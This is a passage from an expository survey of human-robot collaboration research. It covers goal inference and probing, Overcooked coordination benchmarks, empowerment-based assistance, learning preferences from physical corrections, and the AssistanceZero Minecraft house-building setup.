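The robot also knows all 30 recipes in advance and starts with an equal belief in each, though a real kitchen would offer clues about which to expect. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* shows that a robot can form its initial belief from how people have arranged their surroundings. But this would not help with a dish that isn't on the list. The researchers suggest that language models could propose candidate goals from a general request and generate policies for the bank.

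### Steering someone who doesn't know it

Someone who sees the robot fetch a spoon may not realise that it did so partly to see what they would do next. But a robot can't entirely avoid influencing people. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues point out in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that an autonomous car affects what other drivers do whether or not it takes this into account. Drivers also influence one another deliberately. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a car that nudges into a lane and makes the cars there slow down.

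Choosing an action for what it will make a person reveal is still a further step, and the burden on that person varies. The spoon doesn't inconvenience the cook, who needed one anyway. Braking in front of a driver to see whether they are paying attention is most dangerous if they aren't. In the simulator study, the car braked less when the driver was distracted, and it moved back into its own lane after nudging into theirs. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people accept such probing, and that people might not always react well to it. They add that probing may change the person, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. The car's estimate would then also be wrong, because it is based on the assumption that a driver's style stays the same.

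The technique also works on people who want to hide their goals. In their second experiment, Ghose and colleagues had a robot play hide-and-seek against a robot controlled by a person. The seeker shows itself to make the hider flee towards a place where the escape routes split. The seeker then moves out of sight and watches which route the hider takes. In a real room, with a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker needed 27 steps on average to catch it. Searching at random took 39 more steps, and chasing the hider took 24 more.

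The kitchen robot is easier to defend because it shares the cook's goal and uses what it learns to make their dinner. It could also tell the cook what it is doing, but a cook who knows that the robot is waiting for a revealing action may start choosing actions to communicate with it. A policy bank of ordinary ways to cook would then be the wrong model of the cook.

A robot can also help without trying to find out the person's goal. *AvE* (2020) adds a reward for the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much control their actions give them over what happens next. This is meant to preserve people's autonomy and doesn't require a list of goals. However, keeping options open is not always enough to finish a meal. In the cooking experiment, the robot that prioritized only generality also kept many recipes possible, but it wasted steps because it avoided the specific work the chosen dish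 needed.

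## Overcooked: partners with unknown habits and tastes

In the kitchens described so far, the robot had to find out which dish a person wanted. In the most widely used simulated kitchen, based on the video game Overcooked, both partners usually know the dish, and the robot has to cope with how its partner works. Players in the game share a cramped kitchen and race to serve orders. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use this simulated kitchen to study how AI agents work with unfamiliar partners.

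Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the standard version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks on a grid put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, each cook moves in one of four directions, stays put, or presses "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on what the cook is facing.

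The human and the robot each have six actions, so there are 36 pairs of actions per step. The planner chooses a robot action and a decision rule that gives the human's action for each possible dish. There is only one dish, so the planner's joint action space also has size 36. If there were two possible soups and only the human knew which was wanted, the size would be $6^2\times6=216$. Even with one dish, planning is hard because the game lasts 400 steps and the cooks can block each other.

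Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. In Coordination Ring, they have to travel around a ring without meeting head-on. In Forced Coordination, neither can make a soup alone, so one has to pass things to the other. In Counter Circuit, a larger ring, passing onions over the central counter is quicker than carrying them around.

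### Agents that have only met themselves

Carroll and colleagues' robot knows the recipe and the rules, but not its partner's habits. Such agents usually learned through self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Self-play had produced champions at Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help. Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake, but in a similar cooperative game, an agent that expects 8 points gets 1 when its partner makes a mistake.

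To train a robot for people instead, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout and trained two networks to imitate the players. One network became the robot's practice partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Self-play agents did far worse with this stand-in than with their own copies, and the robot trained with the imitation network did much better than they did. A planner with the wrong model of the human could do worse still, because it got stuck in loops.

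Sixty people recruited online then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The robot trained with imitations of people scored significantly higher overall than both self-play agents and agents trained in a varied population. It was ahead in three layouts and about level with the best alternative in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents kept to one route to the serving area, and people learned to get out of the way.

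The better robot learned one model of an average human during training and reacted to whatever its partner did, without learning about that partner in particular. In Coordination Ring, it often carried onions in the same direction the human was going, while self-play agents acted as if the human would go in one particular direction and kept colliding.

### Strange partners or strange kitchens?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. Imitated people behave more erratically than a trained agent, so practising with them exposes the robot to more situations, and this variety alone might help it play better with people. The researchers thought this unlikely, partly because their planners could handle any situation and still did badly with the wrong partner.

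Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested this explanation with AI partners. They trained ten agents separately and paired them with one another, a test called cross-play. They then repeated the training, but started the practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself.

| Layout | Ordinary training: with itself | Ordinary training: with others | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with others |
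|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures with new partners came from unfamiliar situations, and that the original game is a poor test of coordination. The table supports this best for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappears. In Coordination Ring, 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain. The total gap across all five layouts falls from 285 points to just under 130. These partners were all AI agents, so the experiment can't show how much of Carroll and colleagues' result with people has the same cause.

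Carroll and colleagues wanted to train one agent on many different kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of working together. Zhang and colleagues have since done this, and varied the partners as well. Their agent also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires it to anticipate its partner. They had 73 people play Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens the new agent had never seen. It scored significantly higher than five alternatives, including an agent trained on varied kitchens through self-play alone, and people rated it as the most adaptable. Varying the partners as well as the kitchens therefore seems to help more than varying the kitchens alone. None of the six agents had practised with models that imitate people, so it is unclear whether human data would still add anything.

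### Working out who is doing what

When a robot makes salad with someone, it may help to know whether the partner is about to chop the tomato or the lettuce. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian Delegation to infer this. The robot knows the recipe, the sub-tasks and everything in the kitchen, but not which sub-task each cook has chosen. It assigns a probability to each allocation, which is a complete assignment of cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, there are four allocations, including two in which both cooks do the same sub-task.

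The robot starts by favouring sub-tasks that the cooks can finish quickly. It then updates its belief in each allocation $k$ from the cooks' actions:

$$P(k\mid \text{history})\propto P(k)\prod_t\prod_i \exp\big(\beta\,Q_{k_i}(s_t,a_{i,t})\big)$$

Here $k_i$ is the sub-task that allocation $k$ assigns to cook $i$, and $Q_{k_i}$ is the value of that cook's action for finishing the sub-task. This is the Boltzmann human model again, with an allocation in place of the reward parameter.

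Take an invented case in which all four allocations start at 0.25. Someone going to chop the tomato steps towards it with probability 0.7, and someone going for the lettuce takes that step with probability 0.2. The same holds for steps towards the lettuce. The partner steps towards the tomato and the robot towards the lettuce. The robot's belief that they have split the work this way rises to

$$\frac{0.7\times0.7}{0.7^2+2(0.7\times0.2)+0.2^2}\approx0.60$$

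and a second pair of such steps raises it to 0.85. The robot counts its own steps as evidence because it uses only what both cooks can see, which helps them reach the same conclusion.

The robot acts on the most likely allocation of sub-tasks. If the cooks have different sub-tasks, it plans a route that allows for the other cook's movements. If they share a sub-task, it plans for both cooks and carries out its own part. In this version, cooks interact with objects by moving into them, so each cook has five actions and the shared plan considers 25 pairs of actions per step.

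Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of agent on three recipes in three kitchens. The table gives the average number of steps per meal.

| Agent | Two of the same kind | Three of the same kind | Paired with other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Same starting belief, no updates from actions | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Updates from actions, uniform starting belief | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
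| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Ignores the other cook's choice | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

The second row is the most useful comparison, because that agent has the same sensible starting belief but learns nothing from watching. It was 2.3 steps slower with two cooks, which could easily be chance, and 6.8 steps slower with three. In this kitchen, much of the coordination came from a good first guess about what needed doing. Watching mattered most for recipes the cooks could finish in several orders, such as a salad in a kitchen divided by a counter, where both cooks had to settle on the same one.

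In the human experiment, 45 people watched six short scenes and judged what each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the other agents did, but no people cooked with any of them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* used Bayesian Delegation as a baseline in its thirty-recipe kitchen.

Similar inference now guides language models too. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a burrito kitchen in which a Bayesian filter estimates the teammate's role, such as cooking rice or serving. A language model receives a summary of this estimate and chooses an action that complements the role. The language-model cook in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) instead estimates how deeply its partner reasons about others. When paired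 with a simple planner or an agent trained in a population, it mostly estimated that its partner didn't reason about others at all.

### A partner who prefers tomatoes

The agents in these studies are all trained to score as many points as possible, but people may not have that goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a layout called Distant Tomato, in which a soup needs either three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup earns more points in the same time. Agents trained only to score points all learned to make onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agents added onions, which made it worthless.

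Yu and colleagues give the practice partners private tastes. Each partner maximises a hidden reward

$$R_w=\phi(s,a_1,a_2)^\top w$$

where $\phi$ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the random weights $w$ set how much the partner likes or dislikes each event. The researchers discard partners that behave too much alike, then train the robot with the rest and with some ordinary partners who want points. The robot never sees $w$. It has to adjust to what its partner does during the game.

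Unlike in an assistance game, the robot here is rewarded for points, so its partner's love of tomatoes matters only because it affects the score. The private rewards mainly serve to generate varied partners. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, including habits that nobody would call a preference, there is some hidden reward that produces it.

They tested the robot with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots. The pair averaged 277.9 points in the Distant Tomato layout, while agents trained by three earlier methods averaged between 15.6 and 23.3 with the same partner. In the onion-only layouts, the robot had little or no advantage when its partners were networks that imitated people.

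Sixty volunteers also played, divided among five layouts. They first tried the agents freely and ranked them by helpfulness, clearly preferring the new one. Then they tried to score as highly as possible. In the Distant Tomato layout, the new agent correctly added tomatoes an average of 1.41 times to a pot that already had some, while the other agents never did. It wrongly added onions 0.21 times on average, compared with about 0.4 for the others. When people preferred onions, all the agents scored about the same.

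But the robot may not have inferred that anyone liked tomatoes, since a rule such as "add whatever is already in the pot" would produce the same correct placements. Fetching a tomato for an empty pot because its partner had made tomato soup before would be stronger evidence. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a harder layout in which all three recipes need both ingredients and the cooks often can't see each other. A single tomato in the pot doesn't identify the recipe, so the robot also has to consider which ingredients its partner goes to fetch.

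In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people can instead state their preferences by telling the agent to do more or less of each of three jobs: delivering soup, adding onions and plating. The points for a delivered soup stay the same, so the settings change who does what without changing the team's goal.

### Help without a guess at the goal

Myers and colleagues avoid inferring preferences altogether in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Like the robot in *AvE*, theirs tries to increase the human's empowerment, or control over what happens next. It maximises a measure they call effective empowerment:

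$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s^+$ is a randomly chosen later state, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the human's current action reveals about that state. If a person is equally likely to walk to either of two pots, and each choice leads to a different later state, the choice carries one bit of information. If the robot blocks the way so that both choices end in the same place, the choice carries none. "Effective" means that the calculation uses what the person tends to do, so options they never use don't count.

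The robot has to see the human's actions and the state of the kitchen, but it needs no model of the human's reward. It learns by trial and error which of its own actions make the human's choices matter more. Myers and colleagues prove that, for a Boltzmann human and a sufficiently long horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward the human can expect on average over all the things they might want. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for this average. The proof assumes that the human's possible wishes are spread evenly over every state of the world. A real cook is much more likely to want soup than an onion left in a corner, and the guarantee doesn't cover any particular wish.

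In Overcooked, the robot helped a network that imitated human play. The table gives the average scores.

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method was best in every layout. But the reward-inference robot was hardly better than one that moved at random, and much worse in Cramped Room, so the comparison is weak evidence of what good inference could achieve. In Coordination Ring, even the best score was less than half of the 20 points that one soup is usually worth. In one game there, the robot waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, which respected the human's choice but delayed the soup, because a different pot was nearly full.

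Myers and colleagues did not test the robot with people, and they warn that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. For example, a couple who have a child give up many possible holidays, so a helper that protected their options might discourage them from having one. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later applied the idea to language models, using a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how helping one person can reduce another's control, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that weighs power across a whole population.

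### Telling a routine from an inference

An agent can score well in Overcooked by following a robust routine, without learning anything about its partners. For example, an agent that always fetches onions when a pot has room and always serves finished soup will work well with many partners. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) points out that many different joint plans score about the same in this kitchen, so the score also doesn't show which plan the team used.

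Counting what each cook does is more informative. *PopGen* (2026) reports these counts for partners that do only half the work. An agent trained with a varied population put about five onions in pots per game when its partner served soup but never fetched onions, and almost none when its partner filled the pots. A self-play agent never added an onion with any of these partners. When its partner filled the pot but didn't start it cooking, the self-play agent picked up 22 dishes per game and served no soup. The agent trained with a varied population clearly acts differently with different partners, though it might only be responding to an empty pot.

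*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) tested whether an agent trained only to make soup also learned about its partner. The partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. The researchers used a simple classifier to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game the classifier did no better than chance, but it became more accurate as the game went on. It was much less accurate for agents that had met the same range of partners but couldn't assign jobs, and so had less use for the information.

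To test whether the information in memory affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers also swapped the partner halfway through a game for one with the opposite strengths. The agent moved the new partner to the other job, which a fixed assignment could not do, and soup production recovered. The experiment shows that the agent inferred ability rather than taste, and no people took part. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) uses a similar swap with partners that have different preferred behaviours, and also tests its agent with people.

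### Hiding the recipe again

The most direct way to rule out a fixed routine is to hide the right dish from one of the cooks, as Gessler and colleagues do in OvercookedV2, their new version of the game. A sign shows the recipe, but only a nearby cook can read it, and wrong deliveries can lose points. In the two Demo Cook layouts, which come closest to an assistance game, the cook who knows the recipe can convey it only through actions, such as choosing which ingredient to put in the pot. In the two Grounded Coordination layouts, that cook can also press a button that reveals the recipe but loses points. In the two Test-Time layouts, the cooks see whether each delivery was right and can use that feedback to develop a code.

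Starting practice games from varied situations was no longer enough on the larger Demo Cook layout. It raised the average cross-play score only from 40 to 60, while agents playing with their own copies scored above 190. The agents had invented private signals, such as placing an ingredient on a particular counter, that a new partner didn't understand.

In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues largely closed this gap with language models (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*). Each model had up to two hours to write a program that plays the game, test it with a copy of itself and improve it. The finished program played without the language model. The table gives average scores for play with separately produced partners of the same kind.

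| Layout | Self-play | Self-play with varied starts | Programs by GPT-6 Astra | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, small | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, large | 40 | 60 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, small | −55 | −17 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time, small | −81 | −55 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time, large | −30 | −12 | 177 | 218 |

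Programs written by different models also worked well together. The researchers read the code and found programs that predict a partner's behaviour, notice when the partner breaks an established convention, and set up a new one. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts when asked, so it had probably not memorised solutions. But the models learned from much of the same text, so they may choose the same signals.

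A person might choose different conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested no human partners, and they warn against treating the scores as evidence that the programs coordinate well with people. Their closest test was in the card game Hanabi, where they paired the programs with bots trained on human games. When given no conventions to follow, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.3 points with these bots, while the bots scored 23.8 with each other.

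## A robot arm corrected by hand: preferences the robot has not considered

A cook in OvercookedV2 who can't read the sign still knows which recipes it might show, but people at home often care about things that no designer listed. Someone watching a robot arm carry their coffee may notice that it tilts the cup, passes too close to a laptop or comes too near their face. The quickest way to correct it is to push the arm.

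Robots that work near people have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the arm behaves like a spring. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go, so a person who dislikes the path has to keep pushing until the task is over. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that people usually push because the robot is doing something wrong, so the robot should use the push to change its objective and finish the task the way the person wants.

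### From a push to a new path

The robot scores a path $\xi$ by its features, such as its speed or its distance from the laptop. The score is $\theta^\top\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the path's total for each feature and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. The robot knows the features but not the weights, which are the reward parameter here.

In principle this is a POMDP in which the weights $\theta$ are hidden and the person's pushes are evidence about them, but no known method solves it fast enough for a moving arm. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore keep a single best estimate, $\hat\theta$, instead of a belief over all possible weights. The robot also plans as if it will know the true weights a moment later, so it never moves in order to learn something, unlike the kitchen robot when it fetched the spoon.

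A push lasts only a moment, while the weights apply to whole paths. The robot first has to work out which path the person seems to want, so it bends its planned path $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push:

$$\xi_H=\xi_R+\mu A^{-1}U_H$$

Here $U_H$ is the push, $\mu$ sets how far the path bends, and $A$ spreads the bend smoothly along it. The human model is a Boltzmann one, in which people tend to push towards paths with a high reward but prefer not to push hard. After some approximations, this gives a simple update rule:

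$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

If the bent path has more of a feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature rises, and $\alpha$ determines how much. The person's effort drops out of the calculation because it doesn't depend on the weights.

In this example, which uses invented numbers and $\alpha=2$, the robot so far tries only to keep its path short. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop.

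| Feature | Planned path | Bent path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from laptop (metres) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Length of path (metres) | 1.00 | 1.02 | −1 | −0.96 |

With the old weights, the planned path was worth −1.00 and the bent path −1.02. With the new weights, the planned path is worth −0.93 and the bent path −0.90, so the robot prefers the bent path and keeps going around the laptop after the person lets go.

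### Ten people and a coffee cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on a seven-joint arm with ten people who had technical backgrounds. In three tasks, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used only impedance control.

With the learning robot, people pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm's path came closer to the desired one ($p<0.0001$ for all three). On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding how they wanted the task done and 4.8 as a collaborator, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the other robot. They did not find the learning robot any easier to predict, and one participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

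In each task, though, the learning robot considered only two features, its speed and the one that needed correcting, so it had little to learn. The researchers also chose the right path themselves, rather than using the participants' own preferences, and showed it to participants beforehand so that they could measure how close the robot came. The study, which compared this robot with one that couldn't learn, therefore shows that people can set the weight of a known feature by pushing.

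### When every option is wrong

In the laptop example, the push also made the robot give slightly less weight to path length, which the person did not intend. Because people often push imprecisely, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) extend the original work in *Physical Interaction as Communication* and try to reduce such unintended learning.

Unintended learning is worse when the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who pushes a robot arm carrying a cup because the arm is too close to their body. The robot considers the arm's height but not its distance from people, and the push happens to lower the arm. The robot concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table and carries it lower from then on.

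Keeping a full belief doesn't prevent this. Suppose the robot considers only two preferences, a low path and a path far from the laptop, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It distinguishes ten kinds of push. According to its human model, someone who wants a low path pushes the arm sideways 2 percent of the time, and someone worried about the laptop does so 1 percent of the time. The person, who wants the arm away from their body, pushes it sideways. Neither preference explains this well, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other:

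$$\frac{0.5\times0.02}{0.5\times0.02+0.5\times0.01}\approx0.67$$

After five such pushes, the robot is 97% sure that the person prefers the low path, even though someone with that preference would make such a push only rarely and by accident.

The robot can also consider that a push may have nothing to do with anything it knows about, in which case all ten kinds of push are equally likely. Even if the robot starts by assigning a probability of only 0.1 to this possibility and 0.45 to each preference, the probability that the push is unrelated to anything it knows about rises to 0.43 after one sideways push and 0.82 after two.

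### Learning less from a puzzling push

Bobu and colleagues give the arm a similar option by having it estimate $\beta$, which designers normally fix in advance. If a known preference explains a push well, the person seems reliable and the robot estimates a high $\beta$, but if none does, the push looks random and the estimate is low.

The estimate uses the person's effort, which the original rule ignored. The robot calculates $u_H^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push $u_H$:

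$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose someone who wants the cup lower pushes down with a strength of 3 and slips sideways with a strength of 0.5. A straight push of 3 would have lowered the arm just as much, so the squared strengths of the two pushes differ by 0.25 and $\hat\beta$ is 14. Someone who wants the arm away from their body might push sideways with a strength of 4 and down with a strength of 3. The difference is then 16 and $\hat\beta$ is only 0.22, because someone who only wanted the cup lower would not waste so much effort pushing sideways.

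The robot uses this estimate to decide how much to learn. In the notation of the earlier rule, the update becomes

$$\hat\theta'=\hat\theta+\alpha\,w\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

where $w$ is the probability that the push concerns a known feature, given $\hat\beta$ and the changes in the features. When $w=1$ this is the original rule, and when $w=0$ the robot learns nothing.

To find out which values of $\hat\beta$ to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm that followed a fixed path. Each person corrected the arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated $\hat\beta$ from the recorded pushes, varying which features the robot knew. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting ($p=0.0017$). Pushes meant to correct unknown features still changed the known ones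 noticeably, so a robot using the original rule would have learned something false from them.

In a second study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's model included the relevant feature, and the two rules did equally well. In the other half, the new rule had significantly lower regret ($p=0.001$), measured here as the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired one. People also reported less unintended learning with the new rule, but they didn't feel that the robot understood or completed the task any better, which is unsurprising because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

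### Genuine but clumsy corrections

The new rule can also make the robot ignore a correction that it could have understood. Suppose the person in the laptop example pushes so awkwardly that $w$ is only 0.1. The weight on distance from the laptop rises to 0.03 instead of 0.30, and the arm returns to its original path. The person would have to push five times to get the result that one push achieved before. This problem did not show up in the user study, but participants had seen the desired path and practised each task first.

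It did show up when people guided the arm through the whole movement. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) recorded 12 people moving a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three features (efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop) and kept a joint belief about their weights and $\beta$.

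When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right preference. When they tried to keep the cup close to the table, a single demonstration was often not enough. The robot added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the movement it scored best drops straight to the table and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as a mistake even though its model included height. It identified the preference more clearly only when the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations.

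The robot also made the opposite mistake. It had no feature for the distance between the cup and a person's body, so when people kept the cup away from themselves, its confidence was low, as intended. But from a different starting position, some of their movements also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Its confidence fell only after demonstrations that ignored the laptop.

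Adding more features won't necessarily solve this, because a robot with enough features can explain almost any single movement. The robot also can't tell whether its list of preferences is incomplete or its model of human behavior is wrong. People who lower a cup gradually may prefer smooth movement, or they may not act as the Boltzmann model predicts. The model is also wrong if the robot mistakenly assumes that people are teaching it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask when it shares a task with someone, or dismiss the correction when it is working alone, though dismissing it would be a mistake if the correction was genuine.

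### Adding the missing feature

A better response is to find out which preference the robot is missing. A person who pushes the robot away from their body could be concerned about hot coffee, personal space or a sore arm, but they can explain which in a short sentence. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people use words to tell the robot which features matter and demonstrations to show how much they matter.

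When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model edits the robot's list of features in three steps. It first adds a feature for distance from the laptop and writes the code to calculate it. It then extends the feature to all electronics, since the person would presumably want to protect a phone too. Finally, it removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a bowl.

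The researchers first tested the new method on a 9-by-9 grid, where a robot had to avoid hot appliances or dangerous ground. They scored each path from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. An earlier method that can only add features scored 1.00 when the robot needed one new feature, but 0.59 when it needed to generalise an existing feature or to add one and remove another. Overall, the new method scored higher than the alternatives, one of which had the language model rewrite the whole list of features at once. They also tested the new method on a simulated arm, and on a real one with people's own words and demonstrations.

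In these tests, unlike in the 2017 study, the relevant feature could be absent from the robot's list. But the person had to put the feature into words, so the robot didn't infer it from actions alone. The language model also relies on common sense about what people usually want, so it may remove a feature that matters to someone with unusual tastes, or protect a calculator they don't care about.

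### Asking about a feature the robot already has

Merker and colleagues, whose robot asks about features that demonstrations have left unclear, study a milder version of the problem. The feature is on the robot's list, but the person may not have paid attention to it. They give each feature its own $\beta_i$, so that the probability of a path is

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

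If someone moves the cup at varying distances from the laptop, either $\theta_i$ is near zero because they don't care about the distance, or $\beta_i$ is near zero because they were concentrating on something else. The robot sees the same movements in both cases, so it has to ask the person which explanation is right.

Twelve people guided a real arm that carried a mug. Before they gave extra demonstrations, the robot either gave no feedback, showed the path it currently rated highest, or named the feature it was unsure about. After it named the feature, its learned reward improved by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two conditions, the reward got worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. These differences were highly statistically significant.

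Most of the benefit came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. After asking about the laptop, it could give more weight to what the new demonstrations showed about the laptop and less to the rest. Without this weighting, the reward got worse (−0.017) even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload either. Five people preferred seeing the robot's path, and five preferred hearing an explanation.

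The preferences in this study were only partly hidden. The researchers gave the robot all four relevant features and told participants to care about all four. The robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't test whether it can identify that feature by itself. In separate simulations, the robot did have to identify it, after a language model had removed irrelevant features, such as distance from an apple or a fork. The model kept only what a "typical human" would consider necessary, so the robot would never ask someone whether they wanted the cup kept away from the fork.

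### When the robot is told the preference

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that simulates a robot arm helping a person with five tasks, including feeding, tooth brushing and washing in bed. The simulated people differ in how much force they like, how fast they want the arm to move and how much they mind repeated contact. The robot receives these preferences in its observations, so it doesn't have to infer them.

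A robot can correctly infer an unusual preference and still fail to act on it, so it may need practice in satisfying such preferences. The researchers trained robots with only five simulated people, chosen because they cared most about speed, and tested the robots with 625 others. The robots performed worse, almost entirely because they adapted poorly to the new preferences. The drop was considerably smaller when the researchers trained them with more people or chose the five at random.

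## Building houses in Minecraft: more goals than can be listed

A few weights were enough to describe what people wanted from the robot arm, and the largest kitchen had 30 recipes. Neither a few weights nor a short list can cover the houses someone might want to build in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the game in which an AI assistant helps a human build a house whose design only the human can see. There are about $10^{400}$ possible houses.

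The world is a grid of 11×10×10 locations, each containing one of ten block types, including air. On each turn, a player can do nothing, move one step in any of six directions, place a block or break one. Every choice of location and block type counts as a different action, so each player has more than 20,000 possible actions. Most are invalid at any given moment, for example because the location is out of reach. The houses come from an earlier study whose participants could build whatever they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept a separate set for testing.

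The reward parameter $\theta$ is the finished house. Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the smallest number of edits (placing or breaking a block) that would turn the current state $s$ into that house. The reward for a step that leads to state $s'$ is

$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

A correct edit therefore earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes.)

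Some of the work requires little knowledge of the house. The assistant can help dig the foundation once the human has outlined it, just as the pie-baking robot could start with the crust. The assistant needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

### Predicting the house block by block

A table of beliefs would need a probability for each of the $10^{400}$ houses, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. A single decision rule would need as many entries, because it lists an action for every house. Even Malik and colleagues' shortcut would have to go through every house.

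Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict each location separately. It gives a probability for each of the ten block types at each of the 1,100 locations, which makes 11,000 numbers. For calculating the expected reward of a single edit, this loses nothing. The number of edits still needed is a sum over locations, so the expected reward of an edit at location $\ell$ depends only on the prediction for that location:

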